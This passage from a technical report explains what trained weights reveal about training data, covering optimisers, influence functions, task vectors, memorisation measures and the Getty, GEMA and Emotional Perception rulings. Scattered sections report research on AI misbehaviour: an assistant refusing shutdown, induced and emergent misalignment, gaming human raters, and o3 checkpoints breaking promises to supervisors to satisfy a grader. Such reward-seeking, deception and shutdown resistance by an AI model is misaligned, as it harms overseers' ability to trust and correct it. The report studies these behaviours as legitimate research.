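Even with a full log, an example's "contribution" can mean either the change made by its own step or the effect of leaving the example out. In the run that ends at 5, the step for target 4 added 2 to w. Without that step, w would have gone from 0 to 4, so leaving it out lowers the result by only 1, because the later step halved the difference that the earlier one had made. Most attempts to trace behaviour to training data try to estimate the effect of leaving the example out.

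### Adaptive optimisers and weight decay

Developers usually train large models with AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. *Straight to Zero* (2025) writes its update as

θ_t = (1 − ηλ)θ_{t−1} − η m_t/(√v_t + ε)

Here m_t is a running average of recent gradients, v_t is a running average of their squares, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. One example's gradient affects many later steps through m_t, and the size of its effect depends, through v_t, on which other examples came before and after it. The final weights are therefore still a sum of updates, but no longer a simple sum of gradients.

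The factor (1 − ηλ) is weight decay, which slightly shrinks every weight at every step, including what earlier updates contributed to it. *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) shows that the weights are an exponential moving average of past updates, in which an update made k steps ago counts in proportion to e^(−k/τ), with τ = 1/(ηλ). The usual λ for language models is 0.1. At a constant learning rate η of 0.0004, τ is 25,000 steps, and an update from 100,000 steps ago has shrunk to about 2% of its original size. In practice the learning rate changes during training, so how much an update fades depends on the learning rate at every later step.

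An old update's contribution to the weights can fade without the network losing what it learned from that update. If the fading starts to raise the loss, new gradients push the weights back. Recent updates then maintain behaviour that the network first learned from old ones.

### Weights that training never touched

In one situation, a finished network does reveal something definite about its training data. A unit i in the first layer computes the sum a_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j, where x_j is the j-th input. By the chain rule, the gradient for one weight is

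∂L/∂W_ij = (∂L/∂a_i)(∂a_i/∂W_ij) = δ_i x_j

where δ_i is the slope of the loss with respect to the unit's sum. Suppose the top left pixel is 0 in every training image. Then every weight leading from that pixel has a gradient of 0 at every step, whatever the rest of the image shows. Under plain gradient descent, these weights end exactly where they began. Under AdamW, m_t is also 0, so only the decay acts, and each weight ends at its starting value times (1 − η_1λ)(1 − η_2λ)…(1 − η_Tλ). Anyone who has the starting weights and the schedule can check for this pattern and conclude, with very little doubt, that the pixel was never lit. The same derivation holds in deeper layers, but there x_j is an activation, so the untouched weights only reveal that some unit stayed silent.

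A token that never occurs in a language model's training text is like the dark pixel. The model's first step looks up a vector for each token in an embedding table, which is equivalent to a linear layer whose input is 1 for the token present and 0 for all others. If a token never occurs, its row only decays. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, using OLMoE-1B-7B, whose training corpus is public. The model has 251 rows with a length below one millionth. None of the corresponding tokens occurred in a 364-million-token sample of the corpus, while every token that did occur had a row with a length between 0.11 and 0.60.

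The sample is less than 0.01% of the 5.13 trillion tokens in the training run, so it can't rule out rare occurrences. The row lengths are better evidence. Of the 251 rows, 250 have lengths between 3.23 and 3.50 × 10⁻¹², close to what the learning-rate schedule predicts for a row that only decayed. Even a few occurrences would probably have moved a row outside this narrow range.

In other models, Liu and colleagues found such rows for Telugu and Basque word pieces, Mongolian words in Cyrillic script, and tags that mark the turns of a chat. These rows hold almost no information about what the tokens mean and are useless as instructions, but they are good records of what the training text lacked. Reading them requires knowing how the model was built. In models that use the same table for input and output, even unseen tokens get a gradient, because every training step lowers the probability of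 all the tokens that did not come next. None of the 101 models of this kind had near-zero rows for tokens that ordinary text can produce, compared with 67 of 190 models with separate tables. If the developers switch off weight decay for the embeddings, unseen rows keep their starting size and don't stand out either.

Weight decay can also damage weights that developers mean to preserve. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) describes a run that added tokens for Indian languages and tried to freeze the rows for existing tokens by setting their gradients to zero. AdamW's weight decay still shrank those rows by about 4% over 8,000 steps. The training loss looked normal, but English scores fell to near-random levels. A uniform 4% shrinkage seems small for so large a drop, and the new rows were also changing, so the shrinkage may not be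 the whole explanation.

### Influence functions

For tokens that did occur in training, we can ask which examples are responsible for a given behaviour. Retraining the network without each example in turn would show this, but it takes too much computation for a large model. Influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s, estimate the result of this retraining from the finished weights.

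Let θ* be the weights that minimise the average loss over N training examples. Adding a term εL(z, θ) makes one example, z, count slightly more, and the minimum moves. Its rate of movement is

dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*)

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss and describes its curvature. The gradient gives the direction in which the example pulls the weights, and H⁻¹ allows for how strongly the other examples resist. For any measured quantity f, such as the log-probability of a certain sentence, the influence of z is

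−∇f(θ*)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z, θ*)

Multiplying by 1/N estimates the effect of adding a second copy of z, and multiplying by −1/N estimates the effect of removing it.

With the single weight w and the targets 4 and 8, the minimum is at their mean, 6, and H is 1. The formula predicts that adding a second copy of the example with target 8 raises w by (8 − 6)/2 = 1. The mean of 4, 8 and 8 is about 6.67, so the actual increase is only about 0.67, but the error becomes negligible with thousands of examples. The formula doesn't depend on the order of training, because it assumes that training continued until it reached the minimum.

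It also assumes that the minimum is unique and that H has an inverse. Large networks violate all of these assumptions. Many different settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, and developers stop training before the loss settles. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) therefore replaced H with a related matrix that always has an inverse. Their method estimates something narrower, namely how the weights would move if one lowered the loss on z while penalising any departure from the present weights and outputs.

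They applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test, they searched the pretraining text for the passages with the most influence on a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with the dialogue but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the top passage was a scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay, and another described a man struggling to survive in a desert. Larger models consistently showed more abstract connections. Influence was also spread over many passages, which suggests that typical outputs don't come from memorising a handful of texts word for word.

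The learning was also not fully abstract, since a passage had significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before the phrases related to the answer. When the researchers reversed the order, the influence fell almost to zero.

Grosse and colleagues checked that their fast approximation matched the narrower quantity, but they did not check that this quantity matched the effect of retraining. They expected the quantity to miss events such as the formation of a new circuit, in which a small change early in training has large effects later. They also searched only part of the corpus and considered only the MLP weights.

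### How reliable the estimates are

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models on the same text without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or supported a particular fact. They kept the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, since the removed sentences presumably made the difference. Then they ranked the training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct answer than the wrong one, and counted how many of the top ten were among the removed sentences.

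The share was as high as 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars" (as opposed to "There are all cars"). It reached 51% for two other patterns and only 30% for reflexives such as "himself", where a simple search for shared words found the right sentences every time. For facts, it was at most 35%. In the models trained on Wikipedia, when the fact linked two names, as in Paris being the capital of France, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the names and 19% mentioned both.

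The method may have picked the right sentences despite these low figures. A model may learn to answer "Paris" partly from sentences that mention Paris alone. For rarer names, the filtering also removed such sentences, but they still counted as misses. Removing the supporting sentences lowered the models' accuracy on well-supported facts by less than four percentage points, so the models evidently got many answers from other evidence. The experiment used one training run per condition, and influence estimates vary from run to run.

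Another approach follows the training log step by step and doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. If example z was used in step s, removing it changes the weights at that step by η_s∇L(z, θ). Each later step multiplies this change by (I − η_tH_t), where I is the identity matrix and H_t is the curvature at step t. For the single weight w, this factor is 1 − ½, which is why a contribution of 2 shrank to 1. The calculation is exact for w, but in a real network the curvature depends on the weights, so errors build up.

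Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that the usual formulas introduce a further error because they describe stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plain method applied to small batches, while most modern models are trained with AdamW. They derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions with the actual effect of leaving an example out of one step. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the estimate ranked the examples perfectly and 0 means no relation.

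| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

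The corrected formula did better in every case, but both formulas did worse at higher learning rates and when more training steps followed the example. For the two language models in the table, the experiments covered only training after pretraining. Pretraining combines high learning rates with very long runs, so these methods are likely to be least accurate for the examples a model saw first.

### Reusing a weight difference

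The effect of one stage of training on the weights is much easier to isolate than the effect of one example. Subtracting the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it gives a difference, τ, equal to the sum of the updates in between. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) calls these differences "task vectors" and shows that they can be used to edit models. Adding the task vectors from several specialised models to their common base produces one model that performs well on all the tasks. The base model becomes less toxic when the task vector from fine-tuning on toxic text is subtracted from it.

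Subtracting τ from the fine-tuned model restores the base exactly, whereas subtracting it from the base produces weights that no stage of training reached. The second operation relies on the assumption that the opposite change in weights will cause roughly the opposite change in behaviour.

The assumption is justified for a single step. If fine-tuning consists of one gradient step on all the data for a task, then τ = −η∇L, as *ATM* (2024) points out, and adding the differences for two tasks is identical to one step of training on both. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) proves that the two procedures diverge after that. For example, if a single weight w starts at 0, one step towards 4 gives a difference of 2 and one step towards 8 gives a difference of 4. Their sum is 6, which is also where one step on both targets together would lead. After a second step, the separate differences are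 3 and 6, which add up to 9, while joint training stays at 6, because the second step in each separate run doesn't take into account the change made in the other.

In larger networks, adding differences often works better than this suggests. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats a common explanation, that differences for unrelated tasks lie roughly at right angles, like the keys in W. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proves for a simplified kind of transformer task that addition works when tasks are unrelated or aligned, and that subtraction works when they are unrelated or contradictory. Linearity can't be the full explanation, because when *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) replaced image models with linear approximations around their starting weights, adding differences gave markedly lower accuracy.

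A single weight difference also records unwanted information, such as the style and subject matter of the fine-tuning examples. To remove it, Fierro and Roger run two small fine-tunings from the same base, one that induces a behaviour and one that induces its opposite. Subtracting one weight difference from the other should cancel what the two runs have in common and leave a direction for the behaviour itself. They then add this direction to a model's weights or subtract it. They used this method, called contrastive weight steering, to reduce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and to induce misaligned behaviour.

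Activation steering adds a vector to the activations during each forward pass. Weight steering often generalized better than activation steering to situations unlike the training examples before it began to damage the model's general abilities. It also partly reversed sycophancy that had developed during fine-tuning for another task, while keeping the gains on that task.

Fierro and Roger also read weight differences as evidence about training. They built an "evil" direction and measured how closely the updates from other fine-tuning runs pointed along it. Their preliminary results suggest that this can detect emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly, even if no test happens to trigger the behaviour. (Other researchers train language models to describe weight differences in words.)

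However, a direction can remain in the weights after the corresponding behaviour has largely disappeared. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers built a steering edit into a model's weights and then fine-tuned the model further. In some runs the behaviour largely reverted, but no run reversed more than 2% of the edit. Later updates had counteracted the edit's effect without removing it. Someone who inspected only the weights might have wrongly concluded that the edit still controlled the model.

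### Is reward written into the weights?

Reinforcement learning trains a network by scoring what it does, and the score is called the reward. People often describe the result as an agent that wants reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this misreads what the reward does. In the simplest method of the kind he discusses, the update after an action is

change in θ = η × R × ∇ log p(action)

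where R is the reward and p(action) is the probability that the network gave to the action it took. The reward appears only as a multiplier. Doubling it doubles the step, but the update doesn't put a description of the reward, or of where it came from, into the weights.

Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press triggers an update that strengthens whatever computations led to that action, and these were probably about rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns that the button causes the updates, it has no evident reason to seize the button, because training never strengthened any thoughts about it. Turner accepts that training could strengthen thoughts about reward in an agent that already acts on them, but he doesn't expect reward to become the agent's main motive.

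Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing agents that pursue it, just as evolution selected for the spread of genes without producing animals that care chiefly about spreading their genes. If reward always comes with reaching a red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for getting reward.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in a comment on the essay that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should therefore favour the reward-seeking policy over time. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, added that the two policies nearly always differ a little in practice. For example, when people supply the reward, an AI can usually score slightly higher by working out what will impress them. Turner's red-object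 argument depends on the two policies earning equal reward, which they don't in such cases.

Whether reward is the optimization target also depends on the algorithm. Turner limits his claim to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a learned model of the world, and he had not analysed systems that start as pretrained language models. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Reward is clearly the target for an agent built to predict reward and pick the action with the highest predicted reward.

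In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader, the program that scores the model's outputs, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set said the reverse. They then gave each copy a task it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards completion, and 9% when they said it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

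In coding tests, the models' tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also grew during training. Their choices changed little over training when the documents set users against developers and left out the grader, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to any documents they read. This supports Christiano's prediction that training favours policies aimed at reward. It is also compatible with Turner's account of the mechanism, because a pretrained language model was trained on text about rewards and graders, and reinforcement learning can strengthen existing thoughts.

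The invented preferences came from documents that the models read after reinforcement learning, so the earlier training can't have stored them. That training apparently strengthened a tendency to act on whatever the model believes about its grader. Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else. Their promise test also doesn't show that a model is a reward optimiser by Turner's definition, which would require it to prefer reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward.

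## Memorised text, and whether a model is a copy or a program

A model's weights can store some of its training text completely enough for the model to recite it. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with public weights on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reproduced almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* word for word from the book's first few words.

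A model's weights can encode a sentence of the book even though a search of the weight file would not find it, as a very small model shows. Suppose the four words "to", "err", "is" and "human" are each represented by a vector of four numbers, with a 1 in the word's own place and 0 elsewhere. Let M be a matrix with a 1 in row 2 of column 1, row 3 of column 2 and row 4 of column 3, and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying M by the vector for "to" gives the vector for "err", multiplying M by that vector gives "is", and a third multiplication gives "human". M consists of three ones and thirteen zeros, but anyone who has the word list and knows to feed each output back in can recover the sentence from its first word.

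One can point to the entry in M that leads from "err" to "is". A transformer, however, computes each next token from all the tokens before it and stores many items in superposition, so it isn't practical to read a book directly from the file. Saying that the weights contain the book means that they determine its text when combined with the architecture and a short prompt. Evidence for this has to show that the model outputs the text and that the prompt didn't supply it.

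### Extraction

Extraction means recovering a passage of training text from a model by prompting it. Researchers usually enter the opening of a passage and check whether the model continues it correctly. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models emit more of their training text when they are larger, when the text occurred more often in the training data, and when the prompt is longer.

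The simplest check takes the most probable token at every step and counts the result as a success or a failure. A finer measure is the probability that the model produces the exact passage. For an opening a and a continuation of n tokens, this is

p(x₁…xₙ | a) = p(x₁ | a) × p(x₂ | a, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | a, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If the model gives each of 50 correct tokens a probability of 0.99, the product is about 0.61, so the model produces the passage in about 61% of attempts. At 0.9 per token, it does so in about 0.5% of attempts, and at 0.5, in fewer than one in a million billion. The passage could pass the simple check in all three cases, because a token with a probability of 0.5 can still be the most probable one.

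A model can produce a correct continuation without recalling it from memory. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that a suitable prompt can make a language model output almost any string. A model asked to repeat "cat" a thousand times will do so whether or not it ever saw such a text. A model can also calculate the value of 2¹⁰⁰, even if the question and answer were in its training data. Neither prompting nor general ability explains how a model could reproduce a *Harry Potter* novel from a few words, because the prompt doesn't contain the rest of the text and general knowledge of English doesn't make the exact wording predictable.

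Morris and colleagues turn this reasoning into a measurement. A text that a model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to write down with that model's help. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language, and count as memorised only the bits that the trained model saves beyond it:

memorised bits = log₂ (max(p_trained, p_reference) / p_reference)

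Suppose the trained model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.99, while the reference model gives each 0.2. Encoding the passage takes about 116 bits with the reference model and less than one with the trained model, so the trained model has memorised about 115 bits of it. If both models can work out 2¹⁰⁰, the answer doesn't count as memorised. The measure avoids the earlier problem that fixed weights have zero entropy, because it applies to one finished model and one text. It depends on the choice of reference model, since a reference that had itself memorised the passage would hide the trained model's memorisation.

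### How many bits a weight can hold

Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training small GPT-2-type models on random sequences, which have no patterns to generalise from. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a list of 2,048, so each token carried log₂ 2048 = 11 bits and each sequence carried 704. As the datasets grew, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, it levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences.

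Morris and colleagues estimate that the language models they trained can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. When each weight was stored in 16 bits, the models averaged 3.51 bits per parameter, with a range of 2.86 to 3.94. Storing each weight in 32 bits raised the average only to 3.83, so most of the extra bits stored no additional text. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the weights that would hold the most.

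Allen-Zhu and Li estimated about 2 bits per parameter in 2024. Morris and colleagues call their figure slightly larger, though it is nearly double. They list Allen-Zhu and Li among researchers who measured capacity by the facts or labels a network can memorise. This probably explains part of the gap, since a count of facts leaves out what the model learned about the wording around them. The random-string measure also counts partial knowledge, so a bit of capacity is not the same as a bit of extractable text. Raising the probability of the correct token from 1/2048 to 1/4 counts as 9 bits out of 11, yet a model that did this for all 64 tokens would almost never produce the sequence.

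The estimates rule out a large model holding a full copy of its training data. Morris and colleagues report that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, or 0.05% of that. The share could be several times higher because text can be compressed, and the capacity tests used models with at most about 20 million parameters. But the gap is large enough to allow for considerable error. The model could still hold individual books, since the text of a novel takes up about a megabyte or less.

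The model therefore memorises some texts and not others, and which ones it memorises depends heavily on repetition. When Morris and colleagues trained models on large sets of web text with duplicates carefully removed, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. They conclude that generalisation explained all the remaining successes. This agrees with Carlini and colleagues' finding about duplicates and suggests that famous books are exceptional partly because many copies and quotations of them circulate.

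A text can also leave a trace without being recoverable. In membership inference, researchers test whether a passage was in the training data, for example by checking whether the model's loss on it is unusually low. In some of Morris and colleagues' experiments, this test scored 0.97 out of 1, although the researchers could not extract any of the passages. They predict that the test does no better than chance on the average passage in a modern model's much larger training set.

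### Separating recitation from general computation

If reciting a text and processing language in general depended on different parts of the weights, an edit could remove one and leave the other. One way to look for such parts is to measure the curvature of the average loss, which is given by the same matrix H that influence functions use. Suppose the loss on each of N training examples has curvature c along some direction in the weights. The average curvature in that direction is then also c. If the direction affects the loss on only one memorised passage, the average is c/N. Directions with high average curvature should therefore be used in computations that many texts share, while directions needed only for single passages should be among the flattest.

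*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) applies curvature to language models in this way. It compares sample outputs from an original model and edited versions, one of which was edited using K-FAC, a standard approximation of the curvature. Given some website text, the original model continued that an item "has been saved to read later from any device", while the K-FAC version wrote that it "is currently saved to" and then drifted away from the text. Both continued the series 127, 137, 147 with 157, 167 and 177. A version edited by another method also continued the series, but it answered several prompts by repeating the word "measure". These samples illustrate the intended result, which is to disrupt recitation while leaving a simple rule intact, but they are too few to show how cleanly the two separate.

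*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measures how sharply an image generator's loss bends as the input image changes, rather than as the weights change. During training, the curvature for training images separates from the curvature for new images as the model shifts to memorising, so researchers can detect the shift without generating any images. But they can't tell from the curvature at a particular image how often the model copies it. The curvature also peaked only when memorisation was already high, so the peak can't be used to identify when memorisation began.

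### Getty Images v Stability AI

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled within a week of each other on whether a model's weights are a copy of works in its training data. The London case was about Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI had trained on millions of pictures, including photographs from the agency Getty Images.

Getty began with broader claims. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Stability did not deny copying the photographs during training but said none of the copying took place in the UK. Getty couldn't show otherwise and dropped its claim about training. It also dropped a claim about the generated images after Stability agreed to block the prompts at issue. Adde's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2026) describes the remaining copyright question as one about importing and distributing the finished model. UK law prohibits dealing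 in an "infringing copy" made abroad, and Getty argued that the weights were one because making them in the UK would have infringed its copyright.

William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that Getty didn't contend that the model stored its photographs. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that training on the photographs had altered the weights. But she found, in a passage that Wiggin (2025) reprints, that the finished weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of learned patterns and features. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* reports that she accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an "article" under the statute. But to be an infringing copy, an article must at some time have contained or stored a copy of the work, and she found that the weights never had.

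On this reasoning, the weights aren't a copy of a photograph just because it shaped them. In this report's terms, the weights were a record of training on the photographs, but Getty's claim required them to store the photographs. In December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal on this point, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) announced the hearing before the Court of Appeal.

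### GEMA v OpenAI

The Munich case did depend on what the model output. *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) is the judgment of Munich's regional court, LG München I, in a suit over nine song lyrics brought against OpenAI by GEMA, a German society that manages music rights. The court had to decide whether OpenAI's models 4 and 4o contained reproductions of the lyrics. German courts count any physical fixation of a work as a reproduction if people can perceive the work from it, directly or with technical aids.

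Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data. With web search turned off, GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot for the text of each song by title, or for its chorus or verses. The chatbot returned clearly recognisable lyrics, though with changes. OpenAI replied that a model stores no particular training data and that its parameters reflect patterns learned from the whole dataset. It added that word probabilities are not in the model, because they form only when the model processes a user's input. This correctly describes activations, but the fixed weights determine which probabilities form for a given prompt, so it doesn't follow that the weights lack the lyrics.

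OpenAI also argued that GEMA had provoked the outputs. To show how a user could do this, it gave the model 13 puzzles, such as finding another word for "without breath" or multiplying 6 by 6, and the combined answers formed lines from two of the songs. The court found that this example supported GEMA, because GEMA's simple questions were nothing like these puzzles. The information measure leads to the same conclusion, since the puzzles specify the words one at a time, whereas a song's title specifies very few of the words in its lyrics. The court also ruled out coincidence, given the length and complexity of the lyrics.

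The court held that the lyrics were physically fixed in the parameters. It compared the weights to an MP3 file, which discards part of the sound but still counts as a reproduction of the music. It also compared them to a type of JPEG image whose information is scattered through the file. GEMA didn't have to identify a separate block of data for each song. The court didn't decide how memorisation works in detail, because it considered the model's ability to generate text that recognisably reproduced the lyrics sufficient.

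German law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. The court accepted that this exception covers copies made to prepare a training dataset, but not copies that remain in the model, because those serve no further analysis.

The court went further than this evidence when it said that training had incorporated the lyrics completely into the parameters, because the outputs contained changes. GEMA attributed the changes to the random selection of tokens after the model calculates their probabilities. That is possible, but incomplete storage would also produce changes. The probability of each correct token would have been more direct evidence, and according to the judgment, OpenAI's programming interface can supply token probabilities. The uncertainty doesn't undermine the main holding, because recognisable parts of the lyrics were enough for it.

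OpenAI has appealed, and Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (April 2026) reported the company's position that the ruling rests on a misunderstanding of how models work. The same Munich chamber extended its approach to music on 31 July 2026. DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO* describes the case, in which GEMA sued Suno, the company behind a song generator, over six pieces of music. GEMA's prompts contained the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, but no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. Suno argued that such prompts narrow the range of possible songs. Lyrics constrain a tune's rhythm but don't specify its notes, so a recognisable melody had to come mainly from the model. The court found that the model contained reproductions of the music. That judgment is not yet final either, according to Groove's *Musik-KI-Anbieter Suno vor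 Gericht* (2026).

### Emotional Perception AI

In a patent case in February 2026, the UK Supreme Court considered whether a model is a program. Patent law in the UK and under the European Patent Convention excludes a "program for a computer" as such. Emotional Perception AI had applied to patent a system for recommending media files. Faegre Drinker's *UK Supreme Court Sets New Standard for AI Patentability in Emotional Perception* (2026) explains that the system trains a neural network to match measurable properties of a file, such as the tempo of a piece of music, with people's emotional responses to it.

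The lower courts had disagreed about whether such a network is a program. According to Mondaq's *Emotional Perception*, a Patents Court judge ruled in 2023 that it is not. The Court of Appeal then held that the network's weights and biases (constant offsets) are a computer program, and restored the refusal of the patent.

The UK Supreme Court agreed that a neural network is a program. According to IPPT's summary, *UK Supreme Court, 11 February 2026* (2026), the court saw no reason to limit "computer" to conventional digital machines. A program is a set of instructions that any kind of computer can follow to manipulate data in a desired way. This is close to reading the weights as a program, although strictly the program is the weights together with the architecture.

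Emotional Perception nevertheless won its appeal. The UK Supreme Court abandoned the test that British courts had used for exclusions from patentability, and Morgan Lewis' *UK Supreme Court Resets Approach to Patentability of Computer Implemented Inventions* (2026) reports that an invention now escapes the exclusion if it involves technical means. The holding that a network is a program therefore didn't decide whether the invention was excluded.

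### Do the rulings conflict?

The Supreme Court's ruling doesn't conflict with the other two, because neither of them applied a copyright rule that depends on whether a model is a program. The London judge found that the weights did not store the works, while the Munich court found that they did. Both findings could be correct, because the cases involved different models, works and evidence, and Cooper and colleagues' results show that memorisation varies by model and by book. GEMA showed the Munich court lyrics reproduced in model outputs, whereas Getty didn't claim that its photographs were stored and had withdrawn its claim about outputs.

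The courts still disagree in their reasoning. The London court distinguished storing a work from learning patterns and features from it, while the Munich court thought this distinction made no difference, because patterns that suffice to reproduce the lyrics also embody them. M supports the Munich view, since "after 'to' comes 'err'" is a pattern and three such patterns make up the whole sentence. An English court could accept this and still reach the same result on Getty's evidence. If a claimant showed that an imported model recites a protected book, the court would face the harder question of whether that amounts to storing a copy.

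### One set of weights as copy and program

M, with the procedure for running it, fits the legal descriptions of both a program and a reproduction. It is a program in the Supreme Court's sense because it instructs a computer to write "err" after "to", "is" after "err" and "human" after "is". It also meets the Munich court's test for a reproduction because it fixes the sentence in a form that people can read with technical aids, although nobody owns the copyright in a proverb. A conventional program that only prints a poem also fits both descriptions.

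A model can also be a program without being a useful copy of its training text. Suppose half the training sentences that begin with "to" continue with "be". M then needs a fifth word, and its first column holds 0.5 for "err" and 0.5 for "be", so it produces "to err is human" only half the time. After training on thousands of different sentences, the column mainly lists how often each word follows "to", and the chance of getting back any one long sentence is close to zero. M is still a program, but at some point it stops being a useful copy of that sentence. The Munich court didn't have to say where that point lies, because a few simple questions were enough to bring out the lyrics. A large language model runs the same weights for every prompt but can recite only some of the works it was trained on, so it can be a useful copy of only those works.

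## Facts in weights: storage, retrieval and editing

A language model that can recite only a few of its training texts can still answer factual questions on many subjects, often in wording that none of those texts used. If its weights store facts as well as passages, researchers should be able to find a fact in them, explain how the network retrieves it, and replace it with another. Most attempts have focused on the MLP blocks, which contain about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters.

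### An MLP block as a memory

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the block as

FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

Here x is the vector of one token, and K and V are weight matrices with the same number of rows. (K is the W₁ of the earlier notation, and V is W₂ with its columns written as rows.) Multiplying x by Kᵀ compares it with every row of K and gives one score per row. The function f, such as relu, then sets negative scores to zero, and multiplying by V adds up the rows of V, each weighted by its score. If the scores are 2, 0.5 and −1, the block returns 2v₁ + 0.5v₂. Each row of K acts as a key, which determines when a memory is active, and the matching row of V is the value that the memory contributes.

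Every MLP block fits this description, including one with random weights, so the formula doesn't show that a trained block has stored anything from its training. Geva and colleagues therefore examined a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys in each layer, trained on Wikipedia text. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 sentence openings from the training text that gave the key its highest scores, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers, a key's openings often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a subject, such as television shows.

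The values were harder to interpret. Multiplying a value by the model's output matrix ranks all words by how much the value raises their scores as the next word. In the upper layers, the top-ranked word matched the actual next word in the example that most activated the key for up to 3.5% of memories, which is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still a small minority. A typical input activated hundreds of memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked next word was not the top-ranked word of any single memory. So a memory in this sense is rarely a fact. The pattern "ends in 'substitutes'", for example, isn't one, and a block's contribution to a factual answer usually comes from many memories together.

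### Tracing a fact through the network

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the parts of a network that matter for a single fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the network three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, so the model usually stops predicting "Seattle". In the third, they add the same noise but restore one saved vector, at one layer and one token. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the second run to the third measures how much that vector contributes to the prediction.

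They applied this to 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the outputs of MLP blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered at most 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve the subject's properties when they process its last token, and that attention in later layers copies these properties to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer.

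Causal tracing changes only activations, and a restored vector carries the effect of every weight that helped compute it. Meng and colleagues therefore had to change the weights of these blocks to test whether those weights hold the fact.

### The rank-one edit

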